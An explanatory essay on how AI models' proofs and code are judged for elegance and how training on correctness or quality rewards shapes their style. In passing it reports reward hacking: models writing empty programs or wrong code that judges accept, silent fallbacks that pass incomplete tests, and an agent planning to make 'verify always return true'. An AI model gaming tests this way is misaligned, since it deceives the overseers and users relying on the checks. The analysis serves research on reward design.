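The bars stand for the number of words. A 900-word proof that shrinks to 750 words has a ratio of 1.2, and a 500-word proof of the same result that shrinks to 250 has a ratio of 2. The 900-word proof counts as more concise, even though it is longer, because a smaller share of it can be cut. The comparison is a tie when the two ratios differ by no more than 10% of the larger one.

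The LLM judge GPT-OSS-120B compares two correct proofs of the same result on computational ease and cognitive simplicity. It picks the proof that depends less on heavy calculation or checking cases for the first criterion, and the one that is easier to follow for the second.

The other two measures describe a model's behaviour over several attempts. For diversity, each model solves a problem four times, and an LLM groups the correct solutions by technique. The score is the entropy of the distribution across groups, −Σ P log P, where P is the share of the model's solutions in each group. Four solutions by one technique score 0, and four by different techniques score log 4, or about 1.39. For adaptivity, the model must solve a problem using a technique the researchers specify, and it succeeds only if the proof is correct and uses that technique.

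Petrov and colleagues turn the comparisons into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength β and predicts how often one will beat another:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_a − β_b + γ))

The term γ allows for a judge's tendency to prefer whichever proof it reads first. The researchers choose the strengths that best fit the results and report 400β + 1200 to make the ratings look like chess ratings. The models' ratings for cognitive simplicity span only 242 points, so the top model should beat the bottom one about 65% of the time. For conciseness, the ratings span over 1,800 points, and the top model should win about 99% of the time.

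Accuracy, the share of problems a model solves with a proof that passes the filter, was a poor predictor of most of these ratings. Its rank correlation with adaptivity was 0.89, which is unsurprising because an incorrect proof cannot count as adaptive, but its correlation with the other four measures was only 0.2 to 0.4. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

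However, the main comparison included only 13 models, so a correlation of 0.3 is consistent with a true value that is slightly negative or as high as 0.7. The correlations also compare models, not individual proofs. They suggest that a model that solves more problems doesn't necessarily write its correct proofs in a better style, but they can't show how correctness and style are related within a single proof.

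The researchers also told the models to change their style. These are the results for the 11 models they could test:

| Instruction | Median change in rating | Median change in accuracy (percentage points) | Worst change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the proof easier to follow | +66 | −1.8 | −14.7 |
| Use less computation | +250 | −2.3 | −13.4 |
| Be brief (mild) | +634 | −5.5 | −15.6 |
| Be brief (strong) | +1,114 | −10.9 | −31.7 |

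When pushed to be brief, models left out important steps or asserted them without proof. Some of those proofs may have had the right idea and a gap that an expert could fill, since a proof had to be complete, as well as reach a correct answer, to count as accurate. Asking for less computation usually reduced accuracy much less. It seems that a model can often find a neater argument without losing rigour, but that shortening the text of an argument is riskier.

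### Wrong proofs that look simple

Petrov and colleagues got their most informative result when they compared all the solutions, not just the correct ones. The five most accurate models lost rating points in 18 of 20 cases (five models on four measures, excluding adaptivity), while the eight less accurate models gained points in 26 of 32.

Step-3.5-Flash, which solved only 34% of the problems, rose from seventh to first for computational ease. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model at 93%, fell from second to seventh. Step-3.5-Flash's wrong solutions were often high-level arguments that didn't work. A proof that skips the hard part has less to calculate and follow, so a judge looking only for simplicity will tend to prefer it.

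The false extension of the domino theorem is attractive in the same way. So a judge using measures like these cannot ignore correctness when grading elegance. The filter solves this problem in ProofRank, but it makes the style ratings depend on a prior judgement about correctness.

Even among correct proofs, the measures miss much of what mathematicians mean by elegance. The compressibility ratio penalizes padding but not clumsy ideas. A terse list of all 108 domino positions on the cut chessboard might be impossible to shorten, while a friendly explanation of the colouring argument could lose half its words. The cognitive simplicity measure may even penalize elegance, because it favours proofs that need few non-obvious ideas. Colouring a blank grid is a non-obvious idea, and Hardy prized unexpectedness.

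ProofRank doesn't measure whether a proof explains its result or whether its steps seem to belong together. The proof that repulsed Srivastava could score well on all three measures that apply to a single proof. Petrov and colleagues call their measures proxies and say that adaptivity is the only one where all readers should prefer the same direction, since a student may want details that an expert finds tedious. They leave it to future studies to examine how different readers perceive the proofs.

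### Rebuilding Euclid from the ground up

Petrov and colleagues also found that 24% of the models' correct solutions used techniques missing from the study's collection of human solutions. In geometry, for instance, models often used coordinates or trigonometry. This suggests that models tend to use different techniques than people do, though the techniques may not be new, because the collection was incomplete.

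Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, looked for such habits in proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, they gave the model only the statement and the definitions, postulates, common notions and earlier propositions it could cite. They then compared the model's citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation.

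Li and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items that two proofs both cite divided by the number that at least one of them cites. The average was about 0.68 between Claude Opus runs and 0.37 between those runs and Heath. About 40% of Claude Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Heath's. They call this style "building from the ground up". Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions barely changed its style.

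The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. The figure of 0.68 comes from three runs of one model, which we would expect to be similar, although Li and colleagues report the same general pattern across models. There is only one human text, so we can't tell how similar two mathematicians' proofs would be. The models also had to list everything they used, whereas Heath often leaves a postulate or common notion implicit. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed the same argument as Heath's, with citations at a different level of detail.

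Some of the difference remains despite these objections. Even when Li and colleagues counted only citations of earlier propositions, the models reached further back than Heath did. In the roughly 27% of Opus proofs that took a genuinely different path, nearly half of the extra citations were to things that Heath's proof ultimately depends on, because the model was often re-proving a result that Heath simply cites.

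Whether a proof is worse for differing from Euclid's depends on the case. Li and colleagues' main example is Proposition 18 of Book V, which says that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Euclid argues by contradiction and cites three earlier propositions. The model cited none of them and worked from the definition of equal ratios, which says that a : b equals c : d if, for all positive whole numbers m and n, ma is greater than, equal to or less than nb exactly when mc is, respectively, greater than, equal to or less than nd.

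A direct proof of this kind can be very short. We need to compare m(a + b) with nb. If n is greater than m, subtracting mb from both reduces this to comparing ma with (n − m)b. By assumption, this has the same result as comparing mc with (n − m)d, and adding md to both mc and (n − m)d gives m(c + d) and nd. If n is not greater than m, then m(a + b) is larger than nb and m(c + d) is larger than nd, so the comparisons agree again.

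Many readers will prefer the direct proof to Euclid's argument. Commentators have long complained that Euclid assumes, without proof, that a fourth magnitude in the required proportion exists, and the direct proof doesn't need that assumption. Going back to the definitions can make a proof longer and harder to take in, as Li and colleagues suggest, but they measured citations and did not ask readers which proofs they liked or understood better.

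### Is a correct proof enough?

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. A proof is formally correct if someone could translate it into a formal system. It has epistemic value if it is well suited to the roles that proofs do and should play in mathematicians' pursuit of knowledge. Epistemic value is broader than elegance, since a long, ugly proof can still teach readers a great deal.

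Weatherall and Wolfson give two reasons why correctness is not enough. The theorem has to interest mathematicians in some field, and a computer could print valid theorems for ever without producing an interesting one. The proof should also help people understand why the theorem is true. They quote William Thurston on the four-colour theorem, that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a massive computation. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof had little to do with doubts about it and reflected a desire to understand it.

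The first reason is about theorems, so it can't explain why someone would prefer one proof of a theorem to another. The second can, and the referees' reports support it. Both flawless lattice proofs established the result, but neither helped readers much in organizing the ideas.

Still, Weatherall and Wolfson go too far when they say that a proof no human can understand does not contribute to mathematics. They grant that knowing whether a claim is true can help mathematicians prove other claims, and that is surely a contribution. The exhaustive domino search would be enough for someone who needed only the answer. They do establish that correctness is only part of a proof's value.

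Their argument that correctness is not necessary is weaker. They admit they can't produce a proof that mathematicians accept but no formal system could express. They doubt anyone could, because logicians would invent a system that could express it. They instead make three narrower points.

No particular formal system is essential. Gerhard Gentzen proved that ordinary arithmetic is consistent by using a principle that goes beyond arithmetic, and his result is still valuable. Mathematicians also accept new results without formalizing them and almost never settle disputes by formalizing them. But these facts concern the choice of system and the way people check proofs. A proof can be formally correct even if nobody ever formalizes it.

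Errors can also be fruitful. While founding algebraic topology, Henri Poincaré wrongly claimed that any three-dimensional space with the same homology as a sphere (roughly, the same holes) must be a sphere. He later found a counterexample and asked a better question, now called the Poincaré conjecture. Work that grew out of it led to four Fields Medals. Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in Gottlob Frege's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, and the failure prompted decades of research into the foundations of mathematics.

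These mistakes were valuable largely because someone found and understood them, which took correct reasoning. Weatherall and Wolfson concede that an incorrect proof cannot justify a theorem by itself, and they attribute the value to the whole process of trying, failing and correcting. This is a reasonable account of research, but it doesn't explain what makes a finished proof good.

First Proof's rejected solutions fail in very different ways. One attempt at a geometry problem cited an earlier paper for a theorem that the paper does not contain. The invented theorem was essentially the one to be proved, so the rest was trivial and nobody learned anything from it. Another attempt at the same problem was explicitly incomplete, but it made real progress beyond the published literature that a mathematician could build on.

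In a remark quoted in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Terence Tao said that machine-generated proofs may pass every check but "lack the penumbra of additional insight" that human work generates. Someone who spends months on a problem learns which approaches fail and why, but little of this may appear in the final proof. A reader who gets only the proof from a machine misses that knowledge, however elegant the proof is.

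Weatherall and Wolfson make the stronger claim that even if a machine's proofs were indistinguishable from a mathematician's, the text would be "essentially sterile", and only what people made of it would count as a contribution. In a footnote they accept that a well-written AI proof could be worth more to mathematics than the work of a lone genius who never shares it. But a human's proof is equally useless if nobody else reads it. Their argument therefore gives no reason to value a machine's proof less than a person's once mathematicians have read both.

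The fifth problem in First Proof's second batch was to determine whether a system described by an equation for a randomly fluctuating quantity can have more than one long-run equilibrium. All three referees judged ProofCouncil's solution essentially flawless and its argument novel. It proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human solution did and used a known tool in a different way. An expert could learn something from it, which is what Weatherall and Wolfson ask of a proof. The referees still thought it should have explained why its central lemma mattered before proving it.

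## What training on correctness alone does to style

Many of the models whose code and proofs drew these complaints were probably trained partly with rewards for correct results. In the simplest mathematical account, rewarding correctness leaves the mix of styles among correct outputs unchanged, even though the reward does nothing to protect style. Real training departs from that account in several ways, some of which researchers have measured.

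### Rewarding whatever passes

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token and picks among them, so one prompt can lead to many outputs. In reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, the model attempts a problem several times, and a program scores each attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make correct attempts more likely and incorrect ones less likely. This process repeats for thousands of problems.

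In mathematics, the scoring program often compares only the final answer with a known one, so a nonsensical argument earns full marks if it ends with the right number.

As *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, this signal depends only on whether an output is correct, not on which correct output it is. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model produces output y, π(y) for the same probability after training, and r(y) for the reward. The goal is then to maximize

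Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the KL divergence, is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as it moves away from the original model. The number β sets how large the penalty for that change is.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard solution. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1) to enforce this and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

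r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y), and collecting everything that doesn't depend on y into a constant, gives the optimum:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Training therefore multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor, exp(1/β), then rescales the probabilities of all outputs, correct and wrong, to add up to 1. If one correct program was three times as likely as another before training, it still is afterwards.

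Suppose a model starts with 10% elegant and correct outputs, 30% clumsy and correct, and 60% wrong, and that exp(1/β) is 20:

| Output | Before | Multiplied by | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elegant and correct | 10% | 20 | 200 | 23% |
| Clumsy and correct | 30% | 20 | 600 | 70% |
| Wrong | 60% | 1 | 60 | 7% |

Users will see much more working code, both clumsy and elegant, still in a ratio of one to three.

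### When one style passes more often

Suppose that two-thirds of the wrong outputs were elegant, so that the starting model wrote elegantly half the time. After training, only 28% of its outputs are elegant, even though the share among correct outputs hasn't changed. Elegant outputs became less common because elegant attempts failed more often.

The derivation also assumes that training can raise the probability of a working program while lowering that of a nearly identical one with a bug. A real model often can't tell the two apart. At the opposite extreme, imagine a model that can choose only the style of its code and then passes or fails by luck. Suppose defensive code, which is full of checks and fallbacks for things that might go wrong, passes 70% of the time and plain code passes 60%. If the model writes defensive code with probability p, its average reward is

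0.7p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.1p

Without a drift penalty, p keeps rising until it reaches 1 and the model writes only defensive code, even though most of its plain programs were fine and the advantage of defensive code was only ten points.

A penalty reduces the shift by an amount that depends on β. Training multiplies the odds of defensive code by exp(0.1/β). With the β of the first example (about 0.33), a model that began with an even split ends up writing defensive code 57% of the time. This rises to 88% when β is 0.05 and almost 100% when β is 0.01.

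Developers often drop the penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that a reward model based on human preferences is accurate only for some kinds of output, and the penalty keeps outputs close to those kinds. A program that checks answers doesn't have this weakness, so removing the penalty saves memory and computation and may improve performance.

That argument is reasonable for accuracy, but it leaves out variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, without the penalty, a model that always gives one correct answer scores as well as a model that keeps all its correct answers in their original proportions. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), output variety kept declining without the penalty. Adding the penalty preserved some variety but lowered training accuracy.

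Whether a move to defensive code is a bad thing depends on why such code passes more often. If the extra checks handle inputs that plain code gets wrong, the reward has done its job. But a fallback can also hide a failure from an incomplete test. A post on the forum LessWrong, *beware llms pathological guardrailing*, gives an example that would look roughly like this in Python:

```python
def get_account_number(connection):
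    try:
        return connection.query("SELECT no FROM accounts")[0]
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

If the query fails, the function returns 0 and the program continues with a false account number, so a test that checks only for crashes will pass. Without the fallback, the program would stop with an error and the test would fail, but the programmer could see from the error what was wrong. The post attributes the habit to reinforcement learning and describes it as almost universal among modern models.

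Karpathy (2025) had made a similar complaint, that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions", the errors a program raises when something goes wrong. He also suspected reinforcement learning, but said he didn't know what the laboratories were doing. *The Coming Loop* (2026), another developer's account, describes models that meet a local failure and add a local defence, when the right fix would be to make the bad data impossible to write. All three accounts are programmers' observations of code, and any cause they name is a guess. The guess is plausible, since the arithmetic above shows how a small advantage in passing tests could produce the habit. But the 70% and 60% in that arithmetic are invented, and someone would have to measure how often each style passes.

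Partial credit doesn't make up for incomplete tests. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared the all-or-nothing reward with one equal to the share of tests passed. Partial credit didn't improve results, because a program that passes more tests is not reliably closer to being correct.

### Losing a style by chance

A style can disappear even if it passes exactly as often as another style. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) demonstrated this with a toy model that chooses among 300 responses. Two groups of 20 responses are correct, each representing a different way of solving a problem, and the other 260 responses are wrong. At the start, the model picks a response from each correct group about 48% of the time.

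Each training step samples 8, 16 or 32 responses and reinforces the correct ones. The two groups rarely appear equally often in so small a sample, and these chance imbalances accumulate. The groups' probabilities drifted apart during training, generally further when the samples were smaller. With unlimited samples, they stayed equal, as the derivation predicts.

The researchers then ran 900 simulations, some with groups of unequal size and all with a small drift penalty (β of 0.01 or 0.05). They counted a group as under-sampled once it was expected to appear less than once per step. Even a good solution cannot earn a reward if the model never samples it. In 832 of the runs, one of the groups became under-sampled within 1,000 steps, and the group recovered over the next 200 steps in only 2.6% of those runs.

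The rarer style is more likely to be lost by chance, whether it is elegant or ugly. In the example with 10% elegant and correct outputs, a sample of eight contains 0.8 of them on average, so the elegant style starts out under-sampled. It might still recover as wrong outputs become less common. The simulations could show little of this recovery because the toy model was already right about 96% of the time when the groups were equal.

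The same researchers reduced this loss of variety in two small Qwen models trained on mathematics. They stored varied correct solutions from the starting model and retrained on a solution only when the model had become less likely to produce it than at the start. For the smaller model, average accuracy on a single attempt was about the same as with ordinary training (24.9% against 24.8%), but the chance that at least one of eight attempts was right was higher (46.9% against 45.4%).

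### Why wrong answers get longer

Elegance usually involves economy, so it matters whether this training makes outputs longer. The details of the algorithm affect length independently of the reward. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes several attempts at the same problem and gives each an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then divides each attempt's contribution by its length in tokens.

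Suppose a group contains four attempts, two correct and two wrong. The average reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which makes the advantages +1 and −1:

| Attempt | Advantage | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 |
| Correct, 400 tokens | +1 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −1 | −0.0025 |

GRPO reinforces each token of the short correct answer four times as strongly as each token of the long one. Among the wrong answers, it penalises each token of the long one less. It therefore favours brevity in correct answers and length in wrong ones, as Liu and colleagues pointed out. They found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose definition doesn't call for it.

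To test the effect, they trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics, once with GRPO and once with a version that omits both divisions. Answers grew longer in both cases as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while the corrected version kept the length under control and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems. The division evidently caused some of the growth in length, which many researchers had taken as a sign that models were learning to reason.

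*RL in Name Only* (2025) supports this with a different comparison. A model trained on both correct and incorrect attempts produced longer outputs than one trained only on the correct ones.

Training on correctness alone seems to have little effect on the length of correct answers. *R²PO* (2026) compares a model after 100 steps of GRPO with the same kind of model later in training, using 100 school mathematics problems. Correct answers averaged 212 tokens both times, while wrong answers grew from 281 to 295. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong answers under GRPO tended to be longer than correct ones, although that could be partly because hard problems lead to both long answers and mistakes.

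GSPO, a relative of GRPO, tends instead to make responses shorter and shorter because correct attempts dominate its updates, according to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026). The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes several newer algorithms that have dropped the division by length. So a reward for correctness doesn't by itself determine whether answers get longer or shorter.

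All these figures count the whole response, including any reasoning before the final answer, and a model might reason for pages and then write a short program. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve qualities of AI-written code other than correctness. Kadam thinks length bias in training "plausibly" contributes to verbose code, but found no study that directly tested its effect on code quality, and knew of no direct measurement of whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code. The GRPO bias also doesn't easily explain bloated code that passes its tests, because it favours shorter outputs among correct ones.

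### What happens to code

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, came closest to measuring the effect on code. They put small bugs into working Python programs, so they knew the smallest possible repair. They then measured a model's excess editing as the share of a program's tokens that its repair changed, minus the share that the smallest repair changed. Human judges who compared pairs of repairs nearly always found the one with less excess editing easier to review.

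A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was trained to repair code and rewarded only for passing the tests. In its successful repairs, it changed an average of about 19 more tokens per 100 than necessary (an excess of 0.189). When the reward also penalized unnecessary changes, the average excess was 0.050, so training on correctness alone had left much avoidable rewriting in place.

This comparison doesn't show that the training caused the rewriting, because it has no figure for the model before training. Zhu and colleagues report that an untrained model scored 0.089 in a separate experiment with exactly one bug per program. The model trained with the penalty scored 0.024 in that experiment and 0.050 in this comparison, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable and can't show whether training doubled the excess.

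*CodeMidas* (2026) compares how an agent worked early and late in reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Early on, 36% of the code fragments that the agent wrote to files had already appeared in its reasoning, and later 63% had. By then, the agent also searched and read more before its first edit.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce the number of steps an agent takes. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the median fell from 150 to 98 on one benchmark and from 102 to 78 on another. A step is an action such as running a command, so these numbers don't measure the length of the finished code.

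In *CodeMidas*, the extra exploration appeared on all three benchmarks tested. Such habits can be expected to spread because a model uses the same parameters for all its outputs, so an update that makes a habit more likely on one task can make it more likely on others. For example, a fallback that earns a reward in a web service could turn up in a ten-line script that doesn't need it. The derivation doesn't account for this because it treats each problem separately.

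Style preferences do seem to carry over in this way. After Zhu and colleagues penalized the 4-billion-parameter model for excessive changes to Python, it also made smaller repairs to real bugs in Java. The average number of tokens it edited fell from 51.9 to 35.3, while the share of bugs it fixed barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%.

Released models have the habits that developers complain about. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified are consistently longer than the human reference patches. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a function with a bug that could be fixed by changing one line. It deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and handling for missing values, none of which the tests required. They also had a model classify 530 repairs by five leading models that were successful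 but changed far more code than necessary, and 64% of these added broad validation, checks or fallbacks.

Anthropic acknowledges some of this in *Prompting best practices*, which warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to over-engineer by creating extra files, needless abstractions and flexibility that nobody requested. It suggests telling the model not to add error handling "for scenarios that can't happen". It also warns that Claude can "focus too heavily on making tests pass" at the expense of more general solutions. Training on incomplete tests would be expected to produce this second habit, but the guide does not attribute either habit to any stage of training.

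Companies also train models on examples and on human preferences, and they rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to separate the effects. Rewards for correctness may not be the whole explanation. Models wrote untidy code before these rewards were widely used. Kadam cites an early study that found style or maintainability problems in 1,930 of 4,066 ChatGPT solutions. The models that pass most often are also not the ones that rewrite the most. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 92% of the programs with an average excess of 0.07, while GPT-5.5 repaired 81% with an excess of 0.30.

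Models can also write in the plainer style when asked. Zhu and colleagues tested 50 model configurations with an ordinary request to fix the function, then added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". With the addition, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of programs repaired rose by 2.3 percentage points.

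## What training for elegance does to correctness

Users can easily ask a model for a plainer style, but on ProofRank, instructions to be brief made some models considerably less accurate. Developers can also reward elegance during training, so that users don't have to ask. This requires a numerical measure of elegance and a rule for combining it with correctness, and a poor choice of either can make the model's work worse.

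### Three ways to score elegance

The simplest way to score a program is to measure its text, for example by counting its tokens, the independent paths through it (its cyclomatic complexity), or the warnings from an automatic analyser. These measurements are quick and consistent, but an empty file scores very well on all of them. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes early experiments in which a model rewarded only for code without detectable defects learned to write trivial outputs, such as empty programs or nothing but comments.

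Coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run, can mislead as a measure of test quality because a model can raise it with tests that check only that a function returns something. *Ockhamareto* (2026) trained a model to write concise test suites and did not reward coverage. Instead, it planted small bugs in the program and rewarded tests that caught them.

An LLM judge with a rubric can assess things that are hard to count, such as whether names are helpful. But judges tend to favour long answers, according to earlier studies reviewed in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026). They also favour their own work, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that they prefer models from their own family even when they grade against a rubric.

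This self-preference is hard to measure, because a judge that ranks its own answers highly may simply write better ones. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, deals with this by comparing the ranks that different judges give the same answer. Without such a comparison, the results are ambiguous. When Kadam had Claude Opus 5.5 grade code from 1 to 5 for readability and maintainability, its own programs averaged 4.30 and those of three open-weight models averaged between 3.55 and 3.96. But an analyser also found fewer problems in the Opus code, about 21 per thousand lines against 27 to 29. A judge from another company, GPT-6.1 Sol, ranked thirteen models in a similar order (rank correlation 0.79), so self-preference probably isn't the main reason for the ranking.

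Developers can also train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of outputs. It needs no rubric, so it may pick up preferences that nobody has managed to write down. The usual method relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which ProofRank used for its ratings. If r(y) is the score of output y, and a person preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss for that pair is

L = −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

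If the reward model scores the preferred output 2 points higher, it assigns the person's choice a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores that output 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss.

The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two outputs' scores, so the model learns which output people prefer, not whether either is acceptable. If every pair in its training data consisted of two working programs, its score for a broken one would be unreliable. *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (2023) warned early on that when a language model judges code during training, the model being trained quickly learns to write wrong programs that the judge accepts.

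A reward model also learns to reward whatever tends to accompany preferred outputs. Suppose people choose the program with more comments in 60% of otherwise similar pairs. The loss is smallest when comments add log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to the score. A model trained on that reward will add comments everywhere, including where people would prefer the program without them. Length has had this effect in practice. Kadam cites a study by Singhal and colleagues in which rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from training on human preferences.

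### Adding quality or making it conditional

Let c be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, let q be its quality from 0 to 1, and let λ be the weight on quality. Developers could add the two, or they could count quality only when the output is correct, which is called a gated reward:

| Output | Added: c + λq | Gated: c(1 + λq) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, q = 1 | λ | 0 |
| Correct, q = 0.2 | 1 + 0.2λ | 1 + 0.2λ |

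With the added reward, the wrong output scores λ and the correct one scores 1 + 0.2λ, so the wrong output scores higher once λ exceeds 1.25. With the gated reward it never does, because every wrong output scores 0 and every correct one scores at least 1. FrontierCode's blockers work like a gate, since a solution that fails any of them scores zero.

A gate does not stop a model from becoming less accurate, though. Suppose a model can attack a problem by an elegant route that succeeds 60% of the time, with a quality of 0.9, or by a plain route that succeeds 80% of the time, with a quality of 0.2. The average gated rewards are

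elegant: 0.6(1 + 0.9λ) = 0.6 + 0.54λ

plain: 0.8(1 + 0.2λ) = 0.8 + 0.16λ

The elegant route gets more reward on average when 0.38λ exceeds 0.2, which happens when λ is above about 0.53. Training will then push the model towards that route, and the success rate could fall from 80% to 60% even though wrong outputs earn nothing. With the added reward, the switch happens at a lower λ, about 0.29 if failed attempts get the same quality scores as successful ones.

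Developers can limit the damage by keeping λ small. Since q lies between 0 and 1, quality can multiply the reward for a correct output by at most 1 + λ. The gated reward therefore never favours a route whose success rate is less than 1/(1 + λ) times that of the alternative. If λ is 0.1 and the plain route succeeds 80% of the time, a more elegant route has to succeed at least 73% of the time to be worth taking.

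How much a lower success rate matters depends on what happens to the failures. If a proof checker catches every one, the model can try again, and at least one of two independent attempts by the elegant route succeeds 84% of the time, more often than a single plain attempt. If an incomplete test suite lets some failures through, users get broken code. Rejecting work that fails a check also helps only if the check is reliable. Kadam cites a case in which an agent planned to "circumvent the tests by making verify always return true".

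The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends that developers who train models to fix problems in software projects use tests as the main reward whenever they are available, and use learned preferences only to supplement them.

### Rewarding cleaner code

After their experiments with quality alone failed, Yao and colleagues averaged the share of tests a program passed with a quality score, which was 1 if the analyser found no defects and 0 if it found any. A program that didn't run scored −1. This reward adds quality to correctness and weights quality heavily, so a program that fails every test but has no detected defects scores 0.5, the same as one that passes every test but has one detected defect.

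These are the results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 519 programming problems:

| Training reward | Passes all tests | No warnings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Analyser only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Average of the two | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Adding quality to the reward did not reduce correctness here, probably because the two goals hardly conflict. The analyser was MyPy, which checks, for example, whether a Python function declares the types of its inputs and outputs. A programmer can usually add those declarations without changing what the function does. The result might be different for a quality that requires a different algorithm. Model size also mattered. When Yao and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on the analyser's score alone, the share of its programs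 that passed the tests fell from 19.7% to 4.4%.

Leaving quality out of the reward could do much more harm. Programs written for 85 database tasks were checked for a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a query. Training the larger model on tests alone raised its pass rate from 65% to 87%, but the share of its programs without the flaw fell from 88% to 6%. With the combined reward, 86% passed the tests and none had the flaw.

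### Learning from pairs of correct programs

Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, trained six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on pairs of better and worse code. They drew the pairs from 120,833 correct solutions to 4,500 programming problems. One set of pairs contrasted the longest and shortest solutions to each problem, another the most and least complex, and a third solutions with and without code smells. The "human code preferences" in the title are therefore measurements of code that stand in for people's choices.

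They compared two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning makes the preferred solution more likely and ignores the other one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses both, without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best model under a drift penalty, π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant. When we put that into the Bradley–Terry loss, the constant cancels:

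L = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)))

This loss can harm correctness even when both programs in every pair are correct. Yin and colleagues give an example in which a model initially produces three possible outputs 30%, 20% and 50% of the time, and the only comparison in the data prefers the first to the second. If training changes these rates to 20%, 0% and 80%, the loss is zero because the model never produces the rejected output. But the preferred output has become rarer, and the model now usually produces the third, which was never compared with anything and could be wrong. In real training runs, they also saw DPO lower the probability of the preferred solutions along with the rejected ones.

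Fine-tuning and DPO both changed the style of the code, and fine-tuning generally changed it more than DPO alone. After fine-tuning on the shortest solutions, 94.9% of the correct programs written by the largest Qwen model were shorter than a reference solution, up from 43.3%. After fine-tuning on the least complex solutions, 96.2% were simpler than the reference, up from 30.0%. Adding DPO after fine-tuning raised these figures to 97.7% and 97.6%.

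Yin and colleagues don't report plain pass rates for the models trained on quality, but their other figures limit what those rates could be. After fine-tuning on short solutions, the model made five attempts at each of 500 test problems. It wrote at least one correct program shorter than the reference for 85 problems, so it wrote at most 425 such programs. If these were 94.9% of its correct programs, it wrote at most 23 longer correct ones and solved at most 108 problems, or 22%. The original model solved 20.8%, and fine-tuning it on a similar number of solutions chosen for correctness raised this to 27.0%. Training on the shortest solutions instead evidently lost nearly all of that improvement, and may even have made the model worse than it was at the start.

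Training for simplicity hurt correctness less than training for brevity did. After fine-tuning on the least complex solutions, the model wrote a correct program simpler than the reference for 22.8% of the problems, a larger share than the original model had solved in any style. The same was true of all six models. Perhaps this is because the shortest of a few dozen correct programs is often dense and hard for a small model to imitate, while the least complex tends to be straightforward.

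### Fewer warnings, but not clearly better code

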